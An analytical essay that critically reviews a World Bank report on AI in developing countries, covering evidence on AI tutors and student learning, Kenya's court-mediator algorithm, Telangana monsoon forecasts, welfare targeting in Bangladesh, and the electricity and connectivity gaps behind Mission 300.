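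That saving comes to less than two cents a month for the average user, who sent 8.4 messages a month, if each message replaces one web page. Speed on a slow connection and the quality of the answers probably matter more. In a blind comparison, raters found inaccuracies in 10 percent of AI answers and 31 percent of search results. The World Bank attributes this preference for AI answers to the Sierra Leonean teachers, but the raters were 25 teachers from around the world. They also saw only one search result at a time, whereas someone searching the web can compare several.

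About 70 percent of teachers used the chatbot in their first month, but only about 25 percent did in the seventeenth. Björkegren and colleagues did not measure students' learning, so a ministry can't tell from their study whether better answers led to better lessons.

In Brazil, software graded students' essays and gave feedback, which left teachers more time to discuss writing with them. The students then did better on a college entrance exam, according to the World Bank.

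A trial in Türkiye suggests that saving teachers' time isn't enough. Alp Sungu and colleagues followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in 2025 for their draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Sungu told FutureEd, an American education think tank, that teachers may be using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the results aren't good enough.

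### When students rely on AI

Sungu had earlier worked on the best-known experiment on students' own use of AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practiced mathematics in four 90-minute sessions in the fall of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and later took a test without AI. KQED reported the results in *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

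| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more than with no AI | 17% lower than with no AI |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more than with no AI | About the same as with no AI |

Students using the ordinary chatbot could ask for the answer and skip the work that would have taught them the method. The other version gave hints that teachers had designed, which prevented the harm. Its users solved more than twice as many practice problems as students with only their textbooks and notes, but learned no more than those students did. Practice scores are therefore a poor way to judge an AI tutor.

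How much the hints helped is uncertain. The World Bank's chart implies that students with the tutor scored only 0.04 standard deviations above those with the ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes put the difference at 0.18.

The Bank cites a second randomized trial, by André Barcaui, in which students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT also did worse afterwards than those without it. It also describes a study by David Strömberg and colleagues of students in grades 7 to 12 in China. In the six months after students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent while their grades on monthly exams fell by 20 percent. Students chose whether to use AI, so some may have been losing interest in school anyway. But grades fell less among those who kept spending as much time on homework, which suggests the damage came from skipping the work. Grades also fell less among later adopters,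 perhaps because students, parents or teachers had learned to manage the risk.

An ordinary chatbot can help students learn when they still put in the time. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test right afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later gain could more easily be due to chance. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the first gain to 0.15. Most students used nearly all the available time, with or without AI, but a teenager doing homework can stop as soon as the chatbot has finished it.

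The few students who had AI do the work for them handed in much better essays than students without AI. A week later, when they wrote without help, they had lost that advantage. Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered people toward using AI to learn, for example with hints, instructions or compulsory note-taking. Test scores improved in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. Written advice alone worked in one experiment and failed in another, so schools probably shouldn't rely on it.

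### Skills at work

Adults can also learn less in the same way. Contractor and Reyes report that programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar software library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. In another study, an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the drafts.

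The World Bank worries that companies will hire fewer beginners if AI can do their work, and will later run short of experts who can spot AI's mistakes. In a theoretical paper, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues extend this argument to the general knowledge people pick up while solving their own problems, such as learning how financial markets work while choosing a pension. If AI solves those problems well enough, people may stop learning, and the stock of shared knowledge could shrink. This possibility comes from a model, and nobody has observed it yet.

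AI already makes it harder for employers to judge applicants by their writing. A few months after ChatGPT's release, 60 percent of applicants to a teaching fellowship in Ghana submitted at least one essay that detection software flagged as AI-written. Such software can be wrong, but reviewers also gave less credit for good writing when they suspected AI. This hurts honest applicants who write well, especially in countries where job seekers struggle to prove their skills.

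The Bank suggests that slower adoption gives poorer countries time to learn from others' mistakes. That time may be short in schools, since a student with a phone and an internet connection can use a free chatbot years before the school has a policy on it. Supervised exams without AI are a sensible first step, because they show what students can do alone and give them a reason to do their own homework.

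## AI in courts, farm forecasting and public administration

The World Bank advises governments to start with predictive AI in back-office administration before they use generative AI in public-facing services. The advice is sensible, but two of the Bank's favorite examples are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Kenya's court algorithm has raised settlement rates only in simulations, and the weather forecast that helped farmers in the Indian state of Telangana does not seem to have come from AI.

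The main argument for using AI in the back end is cost. Thousands of teachers, nurses or citizens would each need a device, a connection and some training to use a front-end tool, so its cost grows with the number of users. In the back end, a few specialists can run one model for a whole country, using tax returns, court files and contracts that the government already holds. But one error can then affect many people. Between 2015 and 2019, a system that the Dutch tax authority used to detect welfare fraud wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people, disproportionately from migrant backgrounds, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021.

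The advice also conflates the distinction between predictive and generative AI with the one between front-end and back-end uses. Predictive AI can work at the front end, as X-ray software does, and generative AI can be useful in the back end. The Bank cites a study in which generative AI turned large scanned tables into data at a fiftieth of the cost of outsourcing, and cut the share of tables with structural errors from 61.4 to 0.35 percent. A ministry with many paper records might reasonably start by using generative AI to digitize them, because a predictive model can't learn from undigitized records.

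### What governments buy

The Bank bases its account of how governments currently use AI on 6.1 million public contracts that GPT-5 sorted. The counts in the Bank's charts add up to 15,760 contracts for AI. Of these, 88.7 percent were for internal functions. Predictive and optimization models accounted for 78.5 percent, and generative AI for 7.6 percent.

| Country income group | Front-end contracts | Back-end contracts | Back-end share |
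|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 338 | 90% |
| Lower-middle | 149 | 1,302 | 90% |
| Upper-middle | 146 | 1,190 | 89% |
| High | 1,443 | 11,156 | 89% |

High-income countries account for four-fifths of the AI contracts, but the back-end share is nearly the same in every income group, so the result doesn't just reflect rich countries. The details for low-income countries are much less certain, because 36 front-end contracts among 15 governments are too few to show what such governments prefer.

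Sorting errors could also matter a lot, because only about one contract in 400 was for AI. If GPT-5 mislabeled one in a thousand ordinary contracts as AI, that would add about 6,100 false entries, nearly 40 percent of the AI total. The Bank's chart notes don't include an error rate.

Contract data also exclude free chatbots and the tools that universities build for ministries at their own expense. In a survey of 32,000 employees in 47 countries that the Bank cites, nearly 70 percent preferred free public AI tools to the ones their employer provided. Generative AI therefore probably accounts for much more than 7.6 percent of AI use in government. A contract also shows only that a government bought a tool, which is weak evidence that the tool works.

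### Kenya's court mediators

Since 2016, Kenya's courts have sent some civil cases to mediators, who have 70 days to help the parties reach an agreement before the case goes to a judge. Court officers used to find mediators by phone and keep records in spreadsheets, and a search could take 10 days. The Bank reports that an algorithm now assigns more than 10,000 cases a year to more than 1,500 mediators, and that most cases get a mediator within a day.

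Farabi, Marti Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *SMaRT*, explain the algorithm meant for this job. It estimates how much each mediator raises the chance of an agreement, after allowing for the type of case, the court, the period and how the case was referred. It does not predict who should win. Estimates for mediators with few past cases stay close to the average, since someone who settled two cases out of two may just have been lucky. A mediator who is one standard deviation better than average raises the chance of agreement by about 13 percentage points.

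For each new case, the program also simulates cases that may arrive soon. It then looks for the assignments with the highest value of

expected agreements − λ × (sum of squared overloads)

A mediator's overload is the number of cases above the preferred limit of three, and λ sets how much weight the program gives it. Suppose the best mediator would raise the chance of agreement by 10 percentage points but already has three cases, while a colleague with room for another case would raise it by 5. If λ is 0.1, the program selects the colleague, because the overload penalty of 0.1 exceeds the best mediator's advantage of 0.05. If λ is 0.01, the penalty is smaller than the advantage, so it selects the best mediator. The program may also hold back a strong mediator whom another court is likely to need more. A court officer makes the final decision.

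The Bank expects the algorithm to increase case resolution by up to 8 percent. That figure comes from a simulation in which the program was given every mediator's true ability, information that no court has. Farabi and colleagues also ran a more realistic version, in which the program started with estimates based on six years of records.

| Rule for assigning cases | Cases ending in agreement | Overload (case-days per mediator per year) |
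|---|---|---|
| Least busy mediator | 46.7% | 0.1 |
| Simple rule, learning from records | 48.9% | 0.3 |
| SMaRT, learning from records | 49.5% | 9.3 |
| Simple rule, true abilities known | 56.9% | 0.3 |
| SMaRT, true abilities known | 61.7% | 52.7 |

With 10,000 cases a year, the realistic version of SMaRT would produce about 280 more agreements than always choosing the least busy mediator. That may be close to the gain over the old manual system, which barely did better than taking mediators in turn. The simple learning rule, which favors mediators with good records and sometimes tries less familiar ones, would produce 220 of those 280 agreements with almost no overload. Most of the benefit therefore comes from tracking which mediators succeed, and courts in other countries could do that without a sophisticated program.

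In its overview, the Bank credits AI with helping to reduce Kenya's backlog, but there is no good evidence for this yet. The Bank calls the algorithm newly deployed, whereas Farabi and colleagues, most of whom work at the Bank, describe automatic assignment as a pilot that SMaRT has yet to run. The time saved in finding a mediator may be due more to the digital platform that replaced the spreadsheets than to AI. The caseload figure is surprisingly high, because the team's records for 2016 to 2025 contain only 30,633 cases, or about 3,000 a year. Either mediation has grown very quickly or the records are incomplete.

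A year-long randomized trial has ethics approval. If it randomizes individual cases, SMaRT could fill the best mediators' caseloads and leave the less effective mediators to the comparison group, which would exaggerate the benefit. The researchers should also ask the parties whether their settlements were fair, since a mediator can raise the agreement rate by pressing the weaker side to give in.

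#### Brazil and Colombia

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses a tool called VICTOR to read appeals and determine whether they raise an issue that matters beyond the parties, a condition for the court to hear them. According to the Bank, VICTOR does in 5 seconds what took a civil servant 40 minutes. This speeds up only one step, so appeals will not end much sooner if they then wait months for a judge. The times also don't show how often VICTOR is wrong.

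Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 that AI may assist judges but may not replace their own reasoning, after a judge had put questions to ChatGPT in a case about medical care for an autistic child. Using AI to sort appeals or suggest mediators fits that rule more easily than using it to draft judgments, provided that officials check the results. If an officer approves every suggestion within two seconds, the AI is in practice making the decision.

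### The Telangana forecast

In its overview, the Bank credits an "AI weather forecasting system" with helping small farmers in Telangana. Some spent up to a third more on their farms, and others had "net savings" of up to $560. The experiment behind this claim is a good one, but it tested a forecast from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. *The value of forecasts*, by Burlig, Jina and colleagues, and their university's summary both make this clear. The institute's published method looks for signs of an approaching tipping point in temperature and humidity in two regions, and does not use machine learning.

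The forecast predicts the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead, early enough for farmers to change what they plant. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* describes how researchers randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. Households in 100 villages got the forecast, those in 50 got insurance instead, and those in the other 100 got neither. The forecast was for an average monsoon, so its effect depended on what each farmer had expected.

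| | Farmers who had expected an earlier monsoon | Farmers who had expected a later monsoon |
|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | 22% less | 21% more |
| Farm profits (imprecise) | $341 lower | $493 higher |
| Running a business off the farm (suggestive) | 42% more | 35% less |

Farmers whose expectations matched the forecast did not change their plans. Severe flooding made the effect on profits less clear, and the profit figures in the table exclude flood-affected farmers. Overall, food consumption per person rose by 7 percent, or about 93 cents a month. The Bank describes the benefits as "more than half as large" as those of large-scale irrigation, but the irrigation scheme it used for comparison was in Rwanda.

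The $560 seems to be an increase in net savings, probably a household's savings minus its debts, rather than money that farmers saved on growing crops. J-PAL lists net savings among its measures of welfare and describes the evidence for an increase as only suggestive. The Bank's wording implies that the figure applies to farmers who did not expand, whose farm profits may well have fallen. Telangana Today's *AI-powered weather forecasts help small farmers in Telangana save USD 560 each* (2026) then presented an upper figure for some farmers as a typical saving for all of them.

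The experiment also covered only one season, in which the forecast was very accurate. Burlig and colleagues note that the forecast had been right in each of the previous ten years. In tests on the past fifty years, however, it was right only about 73 percent of the time. The farmers who trust it most could suffer the largest losses when it is wrong.

#### Forecasts that do use AI

India's agriculture ministry has since used AI in monsoon forecasts on a far larger scale, sending them weekly to 38 million farmers in 13 states in 2025. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports an earlier comparison of how well six global AI models predicted when the rains would start locally. The program used two of the models.

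These models were not good enough alone. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) sets an unusually demanding standard by requiring a forecast to beat what a farmer can already work out by looking outside. In one region, the rains start after June 26 in only about 21 percent of years, and in the week after June 26 in about 9 percent. A farmer who is still waiting for rain on June 26 can therefore put the chance that it will start in the next week at roughly 9/21, or 42 percent.

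At longer lead times, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this simple updating of the odds, so the team blended the two. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the blend's predicted probabilities were about 15 percent more accurate one week ahead, with a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead. In 2025 the system correctly predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's advance.

Aitken and colleagues measured the quality of the forecasts, not their effect on the farmers who received them. They argue that a single season's profits would be a poor test of that effect, because a cautious farmer may accept a lower average profit to avoid ruin. Together with the Telangana experiment, their results make a good case for AI forecasting, because farmers act on reliable forecasts and AI helps produce them. AI forecasts are also cheap to run, since a trained model may need only a laptop. But the two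 studies examined different forecasts, so a trial of the newer one would be well worth its cost.

### Advice for farmers

The Bank is enthusiastic about AI advice on crops, but its strongest evidence comes from simpler services. Ama Krushi, a phone service for farmers in the Indian state of Odisha, raised harvests and reduced severe crop losses in a randomized trial. Its benefits were worth 9 to 15 times its costs. However, it began in 2018 with phone calls and recorded messages, and added AI later. Its success shows that timely advice by phone is valuable, but a chatbot might add little.

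The evidence on newer AI services is weaker. Users of Virtual Agronomist, a chatbot available in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbors who didn't use it. Gains that large would be extraordinary from advice alone, and the Bank acknowledges that farmers who sign up may already be more skilled or better supplied.

Generative AI has less of a cost advantage than the Bank implies. Visits from farm advisers cost $30 to $35 per farmer a year, group video sessions about $3.50, and services like Ama Krushi as little as $0.15. The Bank expects generative AI to cost a tenth as much as earlier digital services, but a tenth of the cost of group video is $0.35, more than twice the cost of Ama Krushi. The Bank also quotes a cost of less than $1 per conversation. At 50 cents, one conversation would cost more than three years of Ama Krushi.

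Unlike a recorded message, a chatbot can answer a follow-up question about a particular field, but it can also invent a pesticide dose. The crop disease app Nuru is easier to trust because a ministry can check its answers against those of a plant pathologist. For open-ended advice, developers can have the chatbot answer from approved local documents and send risky questions to a person, though this brings back some of the staff costs.

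### Choosing whom to audit and whom to help

Predictive AI is well suited to audits because a government can inspect only a few of the places where money might go missing. Elliott Ash and colleagues trained a model on the budgets of Brazilian municipalities and the results of past corruption audits. In their simulations, audits targeted with the model found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits.

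Brazil's federal auditors had chosen municipalities by lottery, so the model learned from a fair sample of local governments, not just those already under suspicion. A government that let the model make all the choices would no longer collect such a sample, and mayors might learn which budget lines attract attention, so it would be wise to keep choosing some municipalities at random. According to the Bank, no one has yet used the model for enforcement. A list of suspects is of little use without inspectors and courts to follow it up, and the Bank notes that this has limited the effect of accurate predictions in cases such as illegal logging in the Amazon and fictitious firms set up to evade tax.

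#### Finding poor households in Bangladesh

Welfare payments are a harder problem because a mistake can leave a poor family without money. Emily Aiken and colleagues tested whether phone records could identify the poorest 21 percent of 106,000 households in Bangladesh. They surveyed the consumption of 5,000 households, then trained a model to predict it from more than 1,500 features of phone use. The usual alternative, a proxy means test, predicts consumption from a household's possessions.

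For 1,000 households, of which 210 are poor, and 210 grants, the results work out as follows:

| Method | Poor households that get a grant | Poor households missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44 | 166 |
| Phone records | 67 | 143 |
| List of possessions | 109 | 101 |

Phone records were closer to a lottery than to the conventional survey in how well they identified poor households. In a later passage, the Bank describes their error rate as about 20 percent higher than the survey's. The gap is 20 percentage points (68 against 48 percent), so the phone model missed about 42 percent more poor households. Missing phones explain little of the gap, since the researchers could link 94 percent of households to phone records. The main problem was that poor and less poor people used their phones in similar ways.

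Targeting grants with phone records saves the cost of visiting every household. If that money goes into larger grants, phone targeting gets more cash to the poor than a household survey does only when the visits would use more than about 38 percent of the budget. If each visit costs $4 and the survey needs nearly five visits per grant, it adds $19 to the cost of each grant, so phone records would be better only for grants below about $30.

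They also make sense in an emergency. During the pandemic, Togo had to send people money quickly and without contact, and the realistic alternative was to choose by area. There, phone data and satellite images reduced the number of poor people missed by 4 to 21 percent. (The Bank's text has "421 percent", apparently because of a lost dash.)

### How to test and buy AI

The Bank recommends testing AI in four stages:

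1. Decide what the tool should achieve and what it has to beat, such as the existing survey.
2. Check its accuracy on local data that it did not learn from.
3. See whether people use it as intended.
4. Compare results with and without it, including the costs and the effects on people it leaves out.

Testing in this order saves money because the early stages are cheap. The Bangladeshi phone model did badly at the second stage, so a ministry with time for a household survey could stop testing there. Kenya's algorithm has passed simulated tests and is ready for the fourth stage. A tool that passes still needs regular checks, because its accuracy can decline as conditions change. In the Bank's government survey, 80 percent of low- and lower-middle-income countries had either no way or only a basic way of evaluating their AI.

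Governments can also tie payment to results. In Rwanda, an agency can describe a problem without specifying the technology, and firms then compete through staged milestones. Another option is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy any product that meets set requirements. Choosing which result to pay for is difficult. A firm that earns a fee for each tax return it flags as suspicious will flag too many, so the tax office should pay only for confirmed cases of fraud beyond the number that random audits would find. Small local firms may also need part of the money early, which milestones allow.

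Governments often become dependent on a supplier before they sign a contract. During a free pilot, a system accumulates records, corrections and links to other software, and by the time the ministry invites bids, only its supplier can realistically win. The Bank therefore wants governments to apply their purchasing rules to pilots too. Contracts should give the government ownership of the accumulated material in a portable form, require connections that work with other suppliers' products, and preserve the right to invite new bids. Small countries may have trouble getting these terms alone, but several could buy together, much as Estonia, Finland and Iceland jointly own the system through which their agencies exchange data.

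Many pilots stall because the budget covers the launch but not the software updates and staff support needed afterwards, when the people who understood the system have left with the contractor. The Bank suggests a permanent internal team with its own budget, and smaller contracts that let the government switch suppliers. Before agreeing to a pilot, a ministry could name the official who will run the system in its third year and the budget line that will pay for it.

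Some systems also look worse in a small pilot than they would nationwide. A program that distributes medicines among clinics can do little in a pilot of five clinics, because it has so few places to move stock between. A ministry could instead introduce such a system one region at a time, in random order, and compare regions that have it with those still waiting.

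## Electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions

AI can get around some of the shortages in poor countries, but most of the uses the World Bank hopes for still depend on electricity, internet access, educated users and working institutions. Low-income countries are far behind on all four. The gaps in power and connectivity are the easiest to measure.

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
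|---|---|---|
| People with electricity, 2023 | Less than half | Nearly all |
| People who use the internet, 2024 | About a quarter | 93% |
| Adults with a mobile phone, 2024 | 63% | 95% |
| Price of a typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | About 60% | About 4% |
| Price of a small broadband plan, as a share of monthly income | 29% | About 1% |

### Electricity

Without power, a school can't charge tablets and a clinic can't run an X-ray machine. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools have no regular electricity, according to the World Bank, and about three-quarters of firms report outages.

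More adults in low-income countries own a mobile phone than have electricity at home, so some owners must be charging their phones elsewhere. An AI service that works by voice call can therefore reach people before they are connected to the grid.

Bright Simons, a policy analyst at the Ghanaian think tank IMANI Africa, writes in BusinessDay that a power plant in Sub-Saharan Africa takes at least seven years, and sometimes 15, to go from approval to first electricity. Transmission lines typically take three to five years, and the local lines that reach new communities often take another three to five.

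#### Mission 300

The World Bank and the African Development Bank launched Mission 300 in 2024 to connect 300 million people in Africa to electricity by 2030. By June 2026 it had connected more than 50 million people in 40 countries, according to the World Bank's *Under Mission 300, A New Way of Doing Business* (2026). The two banks had committed nearly $15 billion and attracted about $4.5 billion in co-financing, and other partners had pledged more than $7 billion for African energy. The plan also needs around $10 billion from private investors, according to African Business' *50 million a year need electricity access to reach Mission 300 goal* (2026). If none of these sums overlap, they come to about $120 for each of the 300 million people.

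The banks began counting in July 2023, so they have averaged about 1.4 million people a month. Reaching the other 250 million by the end of 2030 would take about 4.6 million a month, more than three times that rate. African Business reported a total of around 44 million in March 2026, which implies that the pace rose to roughly 2 million a month that spring, still less than half of what the target requires.

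The Rockefeller Foundation, which helps fund the initiative, expects a sharp rise by 2028 as projects approved in 2025 and 2026 start to produce results. Projects in the pipeline cover almost 200 million people. Even if all of them finish on time, the total would fall about 50 million short of the target.

Simons argues in BusinessDay that the banks have mostly relabeled older work. In the African Development Bank's published data, he found that 99.5 percent of the people counted had gained power through projects that predate the launch. The World Bank, which accounts for most of the total, likewise counts everyone its projects have connected since July 2023, regardless of when it approved the projects. The banks defend this method in Xinhua's *Over 50 mln Africans connected to electricity under continental power access program* (2026), saying that large projects take years to deliver, so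 new ones alone could never reach the target. That is a reasonable way to run a program, but the 50 million figure therefore doesn't show how many people have power because of Mission 300.

Simons is less convincing on Tanzania, where the World Bank reports that 7.5 million people have gained access to power, a fivefold increase in pace. He points out that a project approved in 2016 had made 1.585 million connections by the end of 2024, enough for 7.9 million people at five per connection. But some of those connections probably date from before July 2023, when the World Bank's count begins. He also doubts the fivefold increase, but his own figures support it. Tanzania connected a little over half a million people a year before Mission 300, and 7.5 million in three years is 2.5 million a year. It is unclear whether Mission 300 caused the increase or the older project had reached its most productive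 years.

About 600 million Africans have no electricity, according to *Mission 300 flips the switch for 50 million Africans* (Moodley, 2026). Even if Mission 300 fully succeeded, at least 300 million would still be without it.

### Internet access and devices

An unreliable digital tool can waste the time of staff who depend on it. The World Bank reports that a more reliable mobile app more than doubled the chances that community health workers in Mali would complete the minimum number of home visits. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 68 percent of rural schools have no consistent internet access.

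Typical connections in low-income and lower-middle-income countries run at less than 25 megabits per second, compared with more than 300 in high-income countries. For a text chatbot, speed matters much less than price. Satellite companies such as Starlink can reach villages that cables don't, but a family that can't afford broadband in town won't be able to afford satellite service either.

The device is often the larger expense. Many people in poorer countries have a basic phone but no smartphone, so they can't use most apps. Governments can help by cutting taxes on handsets. The World Bank cites an estimate that these taxes reduce welfare by more than three times the revenue they raise. After Kenya removed its 16 percent value added tax on handsets in 2009, purchases rose by more than 200 percent. That figure comes from a study by Deloitte and GSMA, the mobile operators' association, which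 has an interest in lower taxes, and phone sales were growing quickly in much of Africa anyway.

Letting people pay for phones in installments also helps. The Bank estimates that the benefit to an average user in developing countries equals a 3.4 to 6 percent rise in annual income. Free phones have a less lasting effect. In Tanzania, giving women smartphones raised their households' consumption, but most of the women had sold or lost the phone within a year.

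Women in low- and middle-income countries are 13 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone and 12 percent less likely to use mobile internet. A review of 76 studies found that adoption of generative AI was about 16 percent higher among men than among women in 2025. Smartphone ownership in poorer countries is about 15 percent higher among men, which could account for much of the gap in AI use there. But the review covers more than 100 countries, including rich ones where most women have smartphones, so smartphone ownership is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

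### Reading and other skills

In Sub-Saharan Africa, 89 percent of 10-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. The World Bank dates this estimate to 2024 in its overview but to 2022 in chapter 7, and the sources it cites are from 2022 and 2023. Children who were 10 in 2022 will turn 18 in 2030, so weak reading will hold back the region's workforce well into the 2030s even if schools improve immediately.

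A spoken chatbot lets people who can't read ask questions, but they still have to judge the answers. A farmer, for example, needs to know her land well enough to tell whether a recommendation suits it. Difficulty judging advice also seems to have hurt the weaker businesses in the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser.

The Bank recommends detailed lesson plans for teachers, grouping pupils by what they know, and early childhood programs. It acknowledges that school systems have long understood these policies but haven't carried them out consistently. AI tutors could take over some of the teaching, but in Sierra Leone they helped weaker students least.

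Many teachers have started using AI without any training in it. In one survey, 51 percent of teachers in the five lower-middle-income countries covered had used AI for teaching in the past year, compared with 39 percent in high-income countries. About 77 percent said they needed training, and 43 percent had received some. The survey covered no low-income countries.

Adapting AI also takes engineers and data specialists. Only 31 percent of African universities offer a dedicated AI program, and courses in developing countries are often five to ten years out of date. Retraining older workers costs money, and upper-middle-income countries spend less than 0.1 percent of national income on all labor market programs, including training and unemployment benefits. Some high-income countries spend up to 0.35 percent.

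### Institutions and start-up finance

Weak institutions can stop an AI business before it has a product. In Ethiopia, a new firm must show an office lease to get a tax number, which shuts out founders who work from home. A new law is meant to fix this, but according to the World Bank, the government had not issued the implementing rules as of March 2026.

Tunisia has moved faster, with a law that gives approved start-ups tax exemptions, simpler customs procedures and easier access to foreign currency. Eligible firms were 18 percentage points more likely to survive. They added an average of 2 workers, compared with 1.8 at other firms, so the law seems to have done more to help start-ups survive than to create jobs.

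Many online AI platforms require a debit or credit card, but in the low-income countries with data, only 8.5 percent of people have a debit card and 1.8 percent have a credit card.

Start-ups are risky borrowers because most have little revenue and few assets to offer as security. Venture capital funds accept more risk in return for a share of the company, but they usually operate as limited partnerships, which some countries' laws don't fully recognize. In many African countries, most start-up investment comes from abroad. A disproportionate share goes to founders with foreign connections, so a talented founder who has never left Malawi may have no investor to approach.

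The Bank suggests mixing public and private money and having governments guarantee part of each loan. If a lender makes ten one-year loans of $100,000 and three borrowers repay nothing, the other seven would have to pay 43 percent interest for the lender to break even. If the government covers half the losses, the rate falls to 21 percent and taxpayers lose $150,000. That is still very high, which is why young AI companies usually need investors more than loans.

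### What governments say is stopping them

The World Bank asked authorities in 129 economies what limits their use of AI, and 57 answered the core questions. For public-facing services, governments in developing countries mainly cited poor skills and connectivity among citizens and front-line staff, but also a lack of AI tools in local languages. For internal administration, the main obstacle was data, because records are scattered across PDF files, old computer systems and the memories of staff.

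Data can be much cheaper to provide than power. In Malawi, agreements with media companies and government agencies increased the supply of high-quality recordings in Chichewa from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. At a preliminary cost of less than $10 an hour, the total is roughly $100,000, about what Mission 300 might spend to connect 800 people to electricity. Government records may cost more to organize, but that work can start before a power plant is built.

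The survey has only 24 low-income and lower-middle-income respondents, so each government accounts for about 4 percentage points of that group's results. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh are not among them. Digital agencies answered the core questions, and their officials in the capital may not know what a village clinic lacks. Electricity isn't among the obstacles in the Bank's charts for this survey or its business survey, so neither survey can show how often power is the main problem.

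### The order of action

Chapter 7 sorts policies by whether a country is adopting, adapting or advancing AI. These are the main steps:

| | Adopt | Adapt | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and internet | Cheap electrification, broadband, affordable devices | Modern grids, faster connections | Large-scale clean power |
| Data and computing | Digital public records | Local-language data, cheaper cloud access | Research data, domestic data centers |
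| Firms | Simple registration, foreign investment, help finding AI suppliers | Start-up support, research grants, government contracts for local firms | Frontier research partnerships |
| Workers | Basic schooling, AI training for teachers | Vocational and university reform, retraining | Frontier research programs |

The World Bank advises most low-income and lower-middle-income countries to concentrate on adopting AI in the short to medium term. It is inconsistent about how strictly adoption should come before adaptation. Early in the chapter, it says the paths are not a fixed sequence, because a tool adapted to a local language can attract people who could not use the original. Later, it says they form "a natural sequence". A country can reasonably adopt and adapt AI at the same time, with a few financial technology firms adapting models while most businesses are still learning to use them.

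Adopting AI requires much of what poor countries lack, so it is hard to choose where to start. Chapter 7 advises governments to work on whichever constraint limits them most, and warns that investing in one area may achieve little if another is missing. It gives no total cost or timetable for meeting these requirements.

If every rural school without regular electricity also lacks consistent internet access, then 32 percent of rural schools have both, 36 percent have only electricity and 32 percent have neither. Bringing power to the schools with neither would not let any of them use an online tutor. Connecting the schools that already have power would raise the share that can use one from 32 to 68 percent. But the schools with neither probably serve the poorest children, so a government that always chose the quickest gain would reach those children last.

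### Power and water for data centers

Data centers' electricity use grew about 12 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, more than four times as fast as all other uses combined. The World Bank cites estimates that AI accounts for about 15 percent of data centers' use, and that their total use will more than double by 2030, mostly because of growth in China and the United States.

A country that uses foreign models over the internet doesn't have to generate this power itself. The 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1 percent of the world's data center capacity, Axios reports. Data centers strain the power supplies of the countries that host them, and some of these countries, such as Uzbekistan, add to the strain by offering data centers cheaper electricity. If a data center uses a fifth of a utility's power at a 30 percent discount, other customers have to pay 7.5 percent more to make up the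 difference. They may also have to pay for new power lines and plants.

Some countries, including China and Germany, have begun to manage data centers' demand for electricity. One method is to connect a new data center only if its operator agrees to use less power at peak times, for example by postponing tasks that aren't urgent. Modeling for the United States suggests that such flexibility could save $40 billion to $150 billion over ten years by reducing the need for new power plants.

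Data centers account for about 560 billion liters of water use a year, and the Bank expects this to rise to about 1,200 billion by 2030. The current total is only about 70 liters per person worldwide, but the burden can be serious locally. In 2022, 72 percent of China's computing capacity was in regions with severe water scarcity. About two-thirds of the water goes into producing energy and a quarter into cooling the data centers directly, so a host country can save more water by choosing a power source that needs little of it than by improving the cooling.

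### Shortcut or reward?

The World Bank recommends AI to countries that are short of skilled people and strong institutions, yet AI is most useful to countries that already have them. According to an endnote in the report, people use chatbots more in countries with better infrastructure, more schooling and stronger institutions, even after allowing for income. At the launch, the Bank listed what AI could do for poor countries and then said, "None of this is possible without first investing in the basics."

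The Bank proposes building tools, such as offline crop apps, for places where power and internet are scarce. Gill said at the launch that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. Mobile phones are a good precedent, because their spread in poor countries did not depend on landlines or universal electricity. Some public uses of AI also require very little from the people they help. For example, a small team can forecast the monsoon for a whole country and send the forecast by text message.

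This answer covers only some of what the Bank promises. In several of the more successful trials, the organizers provided what the AI tools needed or the site already had it. The mathematics tutor in Ghana came with phones, and staff in Sierra Leone's schools charged the devices and fixed problems. The Nairobi clinics that tested AI advice already had electronic records. A ministry that buys only the software is likely to get worse results, and adding the rest will cost far more than the advertised price.

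AI therefore speeds up development where it can replace a missing specialist without requiring much of the user. The benefits of larger changes, such as reorganizing a company or a hospital around AI, tend to go to economies that have already developed.

Funding is the other difficulty. In June 2026, two months before it called AI a "lifeline", the Bank warned that the poorest countries were burdened by debt and weak investment and had little capacity to build the necessary infrastructure and skills. Axios quotes Gill's warning that AI "could widen rather than narrow the gap between rich and poor countries". Both positions can hold only if someone else pays for much of the infrastructure and training, and aid is shrinking. The United States effectively scrapped its aid agency in 2025, and European aid budgets are falling. African Business notes that Mission 300 is partly protected because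 the development banks have already set aside most of its funding, but that the cuts could make it harder to pay for supporting work such as feasibility studies.

The Bank's advice to invest in electricity and reading is safe because both would raise incomes even if AI brought fewer benefits than expected. It would have been good advice before ChatGPT, and not all the gains from following it would be due to AI. In a heavily indebted country, a national data center could take a lot of money away from power lines and schools, while a cheap text-message service would take little.

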